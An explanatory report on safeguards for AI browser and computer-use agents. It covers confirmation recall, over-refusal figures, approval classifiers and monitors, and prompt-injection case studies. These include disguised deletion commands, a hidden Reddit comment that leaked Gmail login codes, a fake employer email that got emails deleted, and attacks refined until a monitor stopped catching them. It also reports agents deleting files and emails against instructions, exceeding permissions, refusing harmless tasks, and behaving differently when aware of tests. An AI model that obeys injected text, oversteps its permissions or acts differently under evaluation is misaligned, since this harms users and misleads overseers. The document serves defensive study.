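### Confirmations, refusals and watch mode

OpenAI's main safeguard was to have Operator ask the user for confirmation. In one published example, a user asks Operator to delete every email with a certain label. Operator selects the emails, says it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed. The user has already requested the deletion, but the pause gives them a chance to check that Operator selected the right emails.

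OpenAI tested confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and reported an average recall of 92%. Recall is the share of cases needing confirmation in which Operator asked for it. OpenAI didn't report precision, the share of confirmations that were needed, so we can't tell how often Operator asked unnecessarily. An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall but be almost useless. The average could also hide low recall in one category, since each had only about 30 tasks.

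OpenAI judged confirmation insufficient for some tasks, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, and trained Operator to refuse them. On artificially generated requests, Operator refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse. It should still have asked for confirmation before completing the other 6%. If the two safeguards failed independently, about one high-risk request in 200 would get past both. The real rate is probably higher, because if the model misclassifies a bank transfer as low-risk, it may neither refuse it nor ask for confirmation.

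The third safeguard, watch mode, paused Operator on certain sites when the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI used it on email services, where a mistake could expose private information. It would have stopped the egg order if it had been active on Instacart, because Fowler had left his computer. Unlike a confirmation, watch mode works even when the model doesn't recognise that a step is risky. But it covers only the sites OpenAI has listed, and it can't make a user who is present pay attention.

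### What a 90% reduction leaves

At the measured rate of five serious errors per 100 tasks, a million tasks would produce 50,000 without safeguards. If safeguards prevented 90% of them, as OpenAI estimated, 5,000 would remain, though uncertainty in the original rate means the number could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 11,000. With safeguards, someone who gave the agent one task a day could expect a serious error about every 200 days.

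The 90% estimate also depends on how carefully users read. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in a share *e* of tasks and asks for confirmation in a share *r* of the cases that need it. If users notice a share *v* of the mistakes they are asked to confirm, the share of tasks that still go wrong is

*e*(1 − *rv*).

With *e* at 5% and *r* at 92%, a user who catches every mistake brings the total down to 4,000 per million, close to OpenAI's estimate. A user who catches half of them still lets through 27,000, and improving recall from 92% to 100% would reduce that only to 25,000. Past a certain point, the user's attention matters more than how reliably the agent asks.

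### Interruptions, refusals and reflexive approval

Confirmations undermine part of the reason for using an agent. Futurism's *Double Agent* pointed out that users of ChatGPT agent have to be present for some of the tasks it is supposed to automate. This is a minor inconvenience for one large purchase, but a much greater one for someone who wants the agent to answer 30 emails and has to approve each reply.

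Operator also refused some harmless requests, a mistake known as over-refusal. On OpenAI's standard refusal test, it avoided this mistake in 55% of cases, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. The test came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so the result doesn't mean that Operator rejected nearly half of all web tasks. OpenAI had deliberately made the first release cautious. Operator's standing instructions also ruled out any task involving alcohol, cigarettes or song lyrics, which would have prevented it from adding a bottle of wine to a grocery order.

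The best evidence that people approve without reading comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked permission before running commands, and users approved 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval. People may examine an occasional, substantial question more carefully than a stream of small ones.

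Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

Shoppers would probably do better than the testers, who were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk. A command is also harder to read than a request to spend $31.43 on eggs. If shoppers did no better, the formula above would give nearly 44,000 serious errors per million tasks, compared with 50,000 with no confirmations at all.

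### From o3 Operator to ChatGPT agent

The o3 version of Operator, released less than four months after the egg purchase, asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI used the same test as for the original model and reported that the new version asked before every financial transaction, the step Operator had skipped when it bought Fowler's eggs. But if the test included about 30 transaction tasks, the average for a category, a perfect score would still be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

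ChatGPT agent's results in July 2025 were more mixed. OpenAI tested it alongside both versions of Operator:

| Measure | Original Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall, as reported at release | 92% | 94% | 91.0% |
| Confirmation recall, as reported in July 2025 | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refusal of high-stakes financial tasks, July 2025 | 92% | 98% | 89.0% |
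| Over-refusal, as reported in May 2025 | 30% | 13% | Not reported |

Overall recall barely changed. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0%, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were grading errors. Among the actions OpenAI considered critical, the agent asked for approval before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. A score of 99.9% requires at least several hundred trials, so this is stronger evidence than 30 tasks without a failure.

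ChatGPT agent was worse at refusing, however, and let through 11% of the high-stakes financial tasks it was supposed to refuse, compared with 2% for o3 Operator. OpenAI kept watch mode, and the agent asked users to confirm nearly all transactions, which should have caught many of these cases. OpenAI therefore depended more on users to stop mistaken transfers.

In OpenAI's tests of harmful web tasks, over-refusal fell from 30% to 13% between the first two versions. The 30% can't be compared with the 45% implied by the original Operator's score on the chat test, because the tests are different.

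These changes limited the egg-purchase failure in financial transactions, but the confirmation results do not show whether the agent became less likely to misread a request as an order.

### GPT-6 Astra's workplace tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which OpenAI placed its models in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project-management and sales software and counted unintended outcomes. OpenAI ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to ask the user for approval, which is on by default for users.

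| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
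| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Astra made 82% fewer unauthorised transactions than its predecessor, Sol, without the policy, and 42% fewer with it. The policy had already prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions, so there were fewer left for Astra to avoid. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in Sol's family, had a rate of 4.6% with the policy, almost as low as Astra's. For purchases, the new model therefore helped users of the default settings much less than it would have without the policy.

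The policy reduced Sol's rate of sending outside messages by only about a third, while Astra's rate was very low even without it. The policy didn't visibly reduce Astra's rate of data disclosure, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. That difference is small enough to be chance.

These rates aren't comparable with Operator's five serious errors in 100 tasks, because OpenAI wrote Operator's prompts to resemble everyday use but designed the newer tests to cause mistakes, using ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The categories also have separate denominators. Sol's overall rate could not be 18.8% if it had made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of all the tests. Astra's 4.3% therefore applies to a group of deliberately difficult cases and is weak evidence of how often ordinary purchases go wrong. It also can't be subtracted from 100% and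 compared with Operator's confirmation recall, which measures whether the agent asked for confirmation rather than what happened next.

The 89% reduction in unintended outcomes that OpenAI announced to businesses came from a separate test during training. OpenAI says Astra also produced 74.7% fewer unintended outcomes than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on that test.

Astra may also be better at recognising tests. When OpenAI replayed tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of runs, compared with 2.56% for Sol. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test, test results will overstate how well it normally behaves. Astra still received about 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct in those replays. This suggests a real improvement, though coding tasks are only indirect evidence of how it behaves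 when shopping or handling email.

### Deletions and disputed purchases in 2026

In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete "temporary office files", according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. Instead, it deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photos. The agent deleted the files with typed commands, which bypassed the Trash, but Davidov later recovered them with help from Apple's support staff, according to the AI Incident Database.

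Davidov had approved a deletion, but not of the photos. General permission at the start of a task doesn't protect files that the agent later mistakes for something else. Asking him to confirm immediately before the deletion might have saved the photos if the request had named the folder and the number of photos in it. A request to approve "cleaning up temporary files" would not have shown him that the agent had misidentified the photos.

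Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to ask before acting, but it deleted hundreds of her emails anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her account of trying to stop it from her phone, failing, and running to the computer. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Her instruction was part of the text given to the model, which could fail to follow it. A block on bulk deletion in the email account would have worked whether or not the agent asked.

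Neither case shows how often agents delete the wrong things. In both, the agents could act more directly than through a mouse and a browser, so the cases are only partial evidence about computer use. The approval process would have had the same weakness if the agents had clicked a delete button.

A mistaken purchase can be harder to undo. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that banks generally treat an agent's purchase as authorised because the customer gave the agent access to the account. American Express was the only card provider it identified as protecting customers against incorrect purchases by AI. A bank may also be unable to tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions, because it may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*,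 2026). In Fowler's case, the bank would have seen an ordinary Instacart order on a saved card.

### Letting a classifier approve actions

In 2026, Anthropic began moving routine approvals from the user to a classifier, a separate AI model that checks each action before it happens. In August it made this "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers and introduced the same mechanism in Claude in Chrome. In October it announced that it was extending auto mode to most other Claude apps.

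In Claude Code, harmless actions such as reading a file skip the classifier. The classifier compares every other proposed action with the user's messages. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive argument can't lead the classifier to approve an action it should block. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might include hostile text. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check reconsiders them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to the user.

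In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions, as a tired user's can. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they stopped.

Those commands were clearly dangerous. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped while trying to help, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier changes. A classifier could make the same error with the egg purchase by mistaking Fowler's permission to add more eggs for permission to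 buy them.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Most of its blocks could still be wrong, because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block, on average, 0.8 dangerous actions and about four safe ones per 1,000, so only about 17% of its blocks would be correct. This is tolerable when a false alarm only makes the agent try another route. If every alarm interrupted the user, people would get annoyed and soon learn to dismiss them.

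These figures come from coding and may not carry over to a browser. It is hard to judge a click without knowing what is at that point on the screen, so in Chrome the check can use the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Claude still asks before certain high-risk actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information, and before opening financial sites. Anthropic prohibits it from trading shares. Users can switch back to approving actions manually.

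Users lose the chance to correct a plausible mistake when approval is automatic. A classifier can compare a purchase with a request for eggs, but it can't detect that the user wanted organic eggs and forgot to say so. The user would notice at once on seeing the basket. Anthropic also holds users responsible for purchases and messages, including those the classifier approved and they never saw. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working computer systems.

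Automatic approval becomes harder as agents work for longer. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents based on Astra that run continuously and take on new tasks without starting afresh. OpenAI tested whether dots kept the permissions for one task separate from those for the next. They exceeded their permissions in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations, only moderate ones such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. In a separate test, dots passed all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed their permissions, so they seem to have more trouble when they must infer that an earlier approval no longer applies.

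## Instructions hidden in web pages and emails

A prompt injection that a stranger has left in an email, a shared document or a comment under someone else's post can also make an agent send a message, delete files or hand over private information. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never types into the agent's chat window.

### Why the model can't tell who is speaking

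A language model predicts what comes next in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The company's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all go into that sequence. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. A company can label the web page as untrusted and train the model to give the user's words priority, but the label is only more text, and the training makes the model tend to follow that priority without the software enforcing it.

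Even in an example that OpenAI published as a success, Operator mistook an instruction in an email for a request from the user. The user had asked Operator only to check Gmail, and one of the emails contained an instruction for Operator to take a survey. Operator described the survey as something the user had requested, but its habit of asking before proceeding protected the user from harm.

Attackers can add to the confusion by making their text look official. The security firm Trail of Bits tested Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. According to the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the agent often acted on text that posed as a user message or system instructions. One fake warning worked until the testers corrected its accidental spelling mistakes, after which the agent recognised it as fraudulent. It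 is hard to tell from a text whether a model will obey it, which is one reason lists of forbidden phrases make poor filters.

### Jailbreaks, software flaws and advertisements

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its maker's rules, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. The wording of the two attacks can be almost identical, but asking the user to confirm an action may stop an injection, because the user doesn't want the action, and won't stop a jailbreak. OpenAI listed the two risks separately when it offered Operator's model to developers. Letting developers rewrite the standing instructions made jailbreaks more likely to succeed, while running the agent outside a browser meant a successful injection could do more damage.

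SQL injection is the ordinary software flaw most similar to prompt injection. An attacker enters a database command where a website expects data, such as a surname. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent safeguard. He prefers to compare the agent to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) similarly argues that nobody can block these attacks as a class without new fundamental science. Both arguments concern the model itself, not how much damage a confused model can do, which depends on the access people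 give it.

Misleading advertisements are harder to separate from prompt injection. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, has said that an attacker's aim can be as modest as biasing the agent's opinion while it shops. If an agent believes an advertisement that falsely calls a laptop the lightest on the market, it has judged badly, as a shopper might. Text that orders shopping agents to rank the laptop first is prompt injection if the agent obeys. The user may get the same bad recommendation in both cases, and might need to see the agent's reasoning to tell which happened.

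An agent can follow an instruction on a web page without any prompt injection taking place. If a form truthfully says "click here to continue," the agent uses that text as information about how the form works, and clicking serves the user's goal even though the user never mentioned the button. If an attacker puts the same words on a button that installs harmful software, the case is closer to fraud, because the agent still clicks as a step in the user's task. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher whose demonstration against Anthropic's beta was described earlier, counts this kind of trick as prompt injection too. His *AI ClickFix* adapts a scam that criminals use on people and shows that it worked on an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model than the one in the beta.

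Rehberger's original demonstration provoked an argument on this point. In Unsupervised Learning's *UL NO. 456* (2024), the security writer Daniel Miessler recalls that he first refused to call it prompt injection because the page told the agent to run a program and the agent was built to follow instructions. He reasoned that if you tell an agent to eat poison and it does, nobody has injected anything. He changed his mind when he noticed that the user had asked the agent only to load the page, and so could expect ordinary browsing. Whether an action results from prompt injection therefore depends on who asked for it and what they expected to happen.

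Users sometimes ask an agent to follow someone else's instructions, such as a manual for setting up a program. The manual then has some authority, but only over the setup. An agent that deletes the user's files because of a line in the manual has exceeded that authority. Developers can't solve the problem by training agents to ignore every instruction they read, because such agents couldn't follow a manual or even complete many web forms.

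### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Changing the attacks, the model or the safeguards can change this rate a great deal.

An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of tries. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure, and some attacks work nearly every time while others never do. An average over many attacks therefore understates the danger from someone who has found one that works reliably.

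The rate also counts only cases in which someone attacks, so it doesn't measure an ordinary user's chance of being harmed. An agent that visits three familiar websites may never encounter an attack, while one that handles a company's public mailbox may encounter them every day.

### October 2024: the first demonstrations

Two days after Anthropic released its beta, the security company HiddenLayer published an attack on it. Martin (2024), in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, describes asking Claude to set up some software by following a document to which he had added a command to delete every file on the system. Claude recognised the danger and stopped. Martin then disguised the command and included a false explanation of why it was safe, and this time Claude carried it out. Claude's caution depended on recognising the command and believing it was harmful, and the attacker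 could influence both.

Rehberger's demonstration appeared at about the same time. *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, reports that a web page got Claude to download and run a program that gave him remote control of the machine. His first, more technical attempts failed because Claude objected to them, but a plain request, of the sort a scammer might make to a person, worked. The persistence that makes an agent useful also helped the attacker. When Claude couldn't find the downloaded file, it searched for it, then changed the file's settings so that it would run.

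As Willison (2024) noted, Anthropic had warned of this possibility, and the sealed-off desktop it recommended would have limited the damage to a disposable machine. Rehberger later pointed out that such a machine may still hold passwords, access keys or a company's source code.

### January 2025: Operator's injection tests

OpenAI tested Operator before release on 31 attack scenarios to which older versions of the model had been susceptible. Without protection, the model's susceptibility was 62%. Adding written instructions about these attacks reduced it to 47%, and it was 23% for the final model, which OpenAI had also made more robust. The figures of 62% and 47% don't correspond to whole numbers of scenarios out of 31, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs.

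The 23% figure overstates the danger from these scenarios, since OpenAI reviewed the results by hand and found only one case that was truly concerning. But all 31 scenarios used attacks that OpenAI already knew about, and Operator might do worse against a new one.

OpenAI also tested the monitor that watched Operator's screen, using 77 prompt injection attempts from red-teaming sessions. The monitor caught all but one, a recall of 99%. Its precision was 90%, which implies about eight false alarms. The attempt it missed was a borderline case that hadn't worked on Operator anyway.

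After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Such quick updates help when attackers reuse a method, but the monitor had been missing about one in five attacks until OpenAI learned of the new ones. Its recall against methods OpenAI has never seen may be closer to 79% than to 99%.

False alarms were rare on ordinary screens. The monitor flagged 46 out of 13,704 harmless ones, or about 0.34%. An agent looks at many screens during a task, however. If alarms are independent, the chance of at least one during a harmless task of 50 screens is

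1 − (1 − 46/13,704)⁵⁰ ≈ 15%.

So a false alarm would stop roughly one such task in seven. If the alarms cluster on a few unusual websites, they would interrupt fewer tasks, but people who use those websites would see them constantly.

As with the classifier in Claude Code, precision would be much lower in everyday use, where dangers are rare. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every attack it caught.

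### Operator after launch

Rehberger paid $200 for a month of access to Operator and got past these protections within weeks. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes how text on a public web page led the agent to open a site where the user was logged in, copy private details, including an email address, a home address and a phone number, and pass them to a page Rehberger controlled. The attack worked with accounts on several well-known sites, among them Booking.com and The Guardian. The sites showed Operator the information because it was logged in as the user, not because of a flaw in the sites.

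Operator's confirmation requests did stop some of his other attacks. When he tried to make the agent change information on a website, it usually asked the user first. Once, early in his tests, it changed his status on the programming site GitHub without asking, but he couldn't reproduce this. He also found a way to leak data that seldom triggered a confirmation. The safeguards tended to activate just before a risky action, after Operator had accepted the attacker's instructions. If they didn't detect the risk, little else could stop the action.

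Some of his attempts set off the monitor, so he waited a few days to see whether it had become better at detecting them. It hadn't, and his refined attacks often worked. OpenAI had shown that it could update the monitor in a day, but it first had to notice that an update was needed.

Rehberger sent OpenAI the details and videos. His demonstrations kept working fairly reliably for about two weeks, and then the specific scenario stopped. OpenAI didn't tell him what it had changed. Blocking one known attack was little evidence that other routes were closed, and Rehberger thought it very likely that more existed.

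### August 2025: the Claude for Chrome tests

When Anthropic announced its pilot of Claude for Chrome, it published the results of its own attacks on the agent, which used 123 test cases based on 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases (about 29) when the agent had only its earlier safeguards, and in 11.2% (about 14) with new safeguards.

In one successful attack, an attacker posing as the user's employer sent an email asking for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claiming that no further confirmation was necessary. While going through the inbox for the user, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking, explaining that the security team had requested it. With the new safeguards, Claude identified the email as a likely phishing attempt and did not delete the messages.

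Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, which hid instructions in places that an agent reads but people rarely look at, such as invisible parts of a page, the web address or the title of a tab. With the safeguards, the success rate fell from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts the test involved. It had also designed some of the safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the result is much better evidence about these four types than about others.

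| Product | Test | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 31 scenarios that had worked on older versions | None | 62% |
| Operator | Same | Written instructions only | 47% |
| Operator | Same | Final model, without the monitor | 23% |
| Claude for Chrome | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Earlier safeguards | 23.6% |
| Claude for Chrome | Same | New safeguards | 11.2% |
| Claude for Chrome | Four browser-specific types | Earlier safeguards | 35.7% |
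| Claude for Chrome | Same | New safeguards | 0% |

The companies tested their agents with different attacks, so the table can't show which agent was safer. Operator's final rate is close to Claude's starting rate only by coincidence.

Anthropic ran all its tests in "autonomous mode", in which Claude asks the user to approve very few actions. By default, the extension asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and users chose which websites it could use. Most people in the pilot therefore probably faced a lower risk than the 11.2% measured in the tests, provided they read the requests. Anthropic also blocked the extension from financial services and some other high-risk categories of site, which avoided the danger there but meant users couldn't use it on those sites.

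Willison gave Anthropic credit for its openness but called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". At that rate, an attacker who reaches 1,000 agents in autonomous mode with an attack of average strength would hijack about 112 of them, at almost no extra cost per victim. Anthropic was halving its failure rate, but 11.2% is still far too high for a tool with access to someone's email. Anthropic agreed that the rate needed to be much closer to zero before a wider release, and later reported a rate below 0.08% on a newer internal test.

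### Comet and Brave's disclosures

Perplexity also released Comet in stages. According to TechRepublic's *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches ‘To Amplify Our Intelligence’*, a beta began in May 2025, and subscribers paying $200 a month got the browser before people on the waiting list. Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) dates the limited release to July and the broad one to October. TestingCatalog described the stages as a way to manage demand and keep the service stable, whereas Anthropic had limited its pilot to learn about safety.

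Before launching Comet, Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to look for injection problems. In April 2025, the firm's testers showed that they could steal a user's Gmail messages when the user asked Comet to summarise a page the testers controlled. They found four working techniques, some of which were more effective in combination. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said that Trail of Bits had helped the company identify and close these gaps before launch.

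On 25 July, researchers at Brave, a rival browser company developing its own agent, reported a similar weakness. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a hidden comment on a Reddit page. If a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent followed the instructions in the comment without any further action from the user. It collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from their Gmail account, and posted both where the attacker could read them. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

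Browsers have long prevented one website from reading what another shows the user, but this does not stop an agent that visits both sites with the user's permissions from carrying information between them. Chaikin and Sahib traced the weakness to Comet passing the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. They also questioned why an agent should be able to open someone's email while summarising a Reddit discussion.

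The repair took several attempts:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the weakness |
| 27 July | Perplexity makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave finds the fix incomplete |
| 13 August | The weakness appears to be repaired in Brave's final test |
| 20 August | Brave publishes its findings |
| After 20 August | Brave finds that this kind of attack can still work and reports it again |

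Perplexity may have blocked the attack in Brave's demonstration while leaving the agent open to variations of it. Brave's update referred to the "kind of attack" rather than the original example. The same explanation might reconcile Polley's statement about the audit with what Brave found three months later.

More findings followed in October. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reported that hidden instructions could make Comet show users phishing links, and Perplexity rated the problem as more severe after the disclosure. Schneier on Security described another test in which Comet sent out private data in an encoded form that got past Perplexity's checks.

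On 21 October, Brave published a second set of findings, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, in which Chaikin and Sahib showed that Comet could pick up instructions from screenshot text almost invisible to a person. A filter that checks only the text of a page would miss such instructions, which is a particular concern for agents that work mainly from screenshots. Fellou, another browser with an agent, had some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones when the user simply asked it to visit the page. Hiding the text keeps the user from noticing it but isn't necessary to mislead the model.

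Willison (2025) observed that Brave didn't say whether either company had fixed these problems. Brave's demonstrations also don't show how often Comet would have resisted, so there is no rate to compare with Anthropic's 11.2%. The AI Agent Index, a database at MIT, found no published AI safety framework for Comet.

### The launch of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas on the day of Brave's second disclosure, without a small pilot first. Anyone with a suitable Mac could use the browser, and paying subscribers could use its agent mode. Researchers had results within hours. One put barely legible text in a Google Docs document and asked Atlas to analyse the document, and Atlas produced a phrase the researcher had chosen instead of a summary. According to Futurism, the technology news site The Register repeated the test successfully. This was a real prompt injection, but it was harmless because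 it changed an answer and didn't make the agent do anything in the user's accounts.

Two other early reports fit the definition less well. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a web page that replaced the contents of the user's clipboard when the agent clicked a button. A user who later pasted without looking could end up on a fraudulent site. The agent had clicked a button with a hidden effect, as a person might, rather than obeyed anyone's instructions.

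The other report, which the OECD recorded in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025), concerned malformed web addresses that Atlas treated as trusted commands, which let an attacker's words pass for the user's. The flaw is in how the browser distinguishes addresses from requests. Programmers can fix it with an ordinary code change, without making the model better at resisting instructions on a page.

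OpenAI's launch post gave little detail about its defences and mostly referred readers to the system card for ChatGPT agent. Stuckey gave a fuller account the next day, and Willison (2025) reprinted it with comments in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, added systems to detect attacks and prepared to respond quickly to new ones. Stuckey still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". He recommended using the agent without access to accounts where possible, and otherwise giving it narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

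Willison thought the rapid response was an advantage, because OpenAI can watch for new attacks across all its users and shorten the time each one works. The first victims would still be unprotected. He was more sceptical of the layers of safeguards, since a determined attacker needs only one way through, and he considered it unfair to expect users to judge which sites are safe. He also tried watch mode, which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away. On GitHub and on a banking site, Atlas kept working after he switched to another application.

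Brave's work on Comet may have made Atlas safer. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations. By December 2025, OpenAI was saying that some prompt injection attacks would probably never go away, according to Fortune (2025).

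## How far defences against hidden instructions have improved

Companies try to stop hidden instructions when they train the model, when the agent reads a page, and just before it acts. They also build automated attackers to find weaknesses before criminals do. Since late 2025 these defences have greatly reduced the success rate of known attacks. Their effectiveness against attacks nobody has tried yet is much less certain.

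### Training, screening and checks on actions

In the earlier example, an agent drafting email replies finds a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger. The agent's first protection is its model's training. Anthropic puts such attacks into simulated web pages and uses reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour it wants, rewarding the model when it recognises the malicious instruction and refuses to follow it, even if the text sounds official or urgent.

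Anthropic keeps a growing library of attacks, collected from its automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use. When an attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models. This training should work best against attacks that resemble earlier ones, and it is hard to predict how a model will react to a new kind of attack.

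For the next protection, Anthropic trains classifiers, which it calls probes, to scan each page or email for signs of an injection before Claude acts on it. If a probe detects a likely attack, Claude gets a warning to treat the text with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. A false alarm therefore needn't stop the task, whereas one from Operator's monitor paused the agent. The drawback is that Claude, which the attacker is trying to fool, still decides how to respond.

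The last protection checks the agent's actions. The classifier that approves routine actions in place of the user can also block injected actions that don't match the user's request. If a user asks for draft replies and a hidden instruction in an email tells the agent to forward confidential mail, the classifier can block the forwarding without recognising the email as an attack. It is much less useful when the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for. If a user requests a summary of laptop reviews and a hidden instruction makes the summary kinder to one brand, the agent takes no suspicious action for the classifier to block.

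Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past the probes and the action classifier independently. If each missed 10% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. The share would be higher if attacks that got past one were more likely to get past the other. This is possible in Chrome because the action classifier may receive a screenshot containing the attacker's text.

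### OpenAI's automated attackers

Human red teamers work too slowly to supply the number of attacks that training requires. A model can produce attacks much faster, but it has to learn which ones work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) pointed out that no single grader can judge every attempt, because attackers can use injections to pursue almost any goal the user doesn't want. It therefore proposed generating the rewards automatically.

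A year later, OpenAI was using a trained attacker against a product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle of discovery and repair:

1. The attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
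3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards.
5. OpenAI sends the new version to users and starts looking for attacks that defeat it.

The attacker has an advantage over criminals because it has access to reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. In one example, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and followed its instructions, sending the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of drafting the reply.

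According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attackers had found only simple failures, such as making an agent produce certain words. The attacker OpenAI used on Atlas could steer an agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and it used some strategies that neither OpenAI's human red teamers nor outside reports had found. In December 2025, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a model trained against the new attacks. Earlier, it had updated Operator's monitor in a day, but only after a red-teaming session had found the attacks. The automated attacker speeds up finding attacks as well as fixing the weaknesses they exploit, but OpenAI didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the Atlas update, so we can't tell how much the update helped.

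OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a more powerful attacker, trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind. The attacker and several defending models learn at the same time through self-play. GPT-Red earns rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earn them for resisting attacks while still completing the user's task, so they can't do well by refusing to work. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

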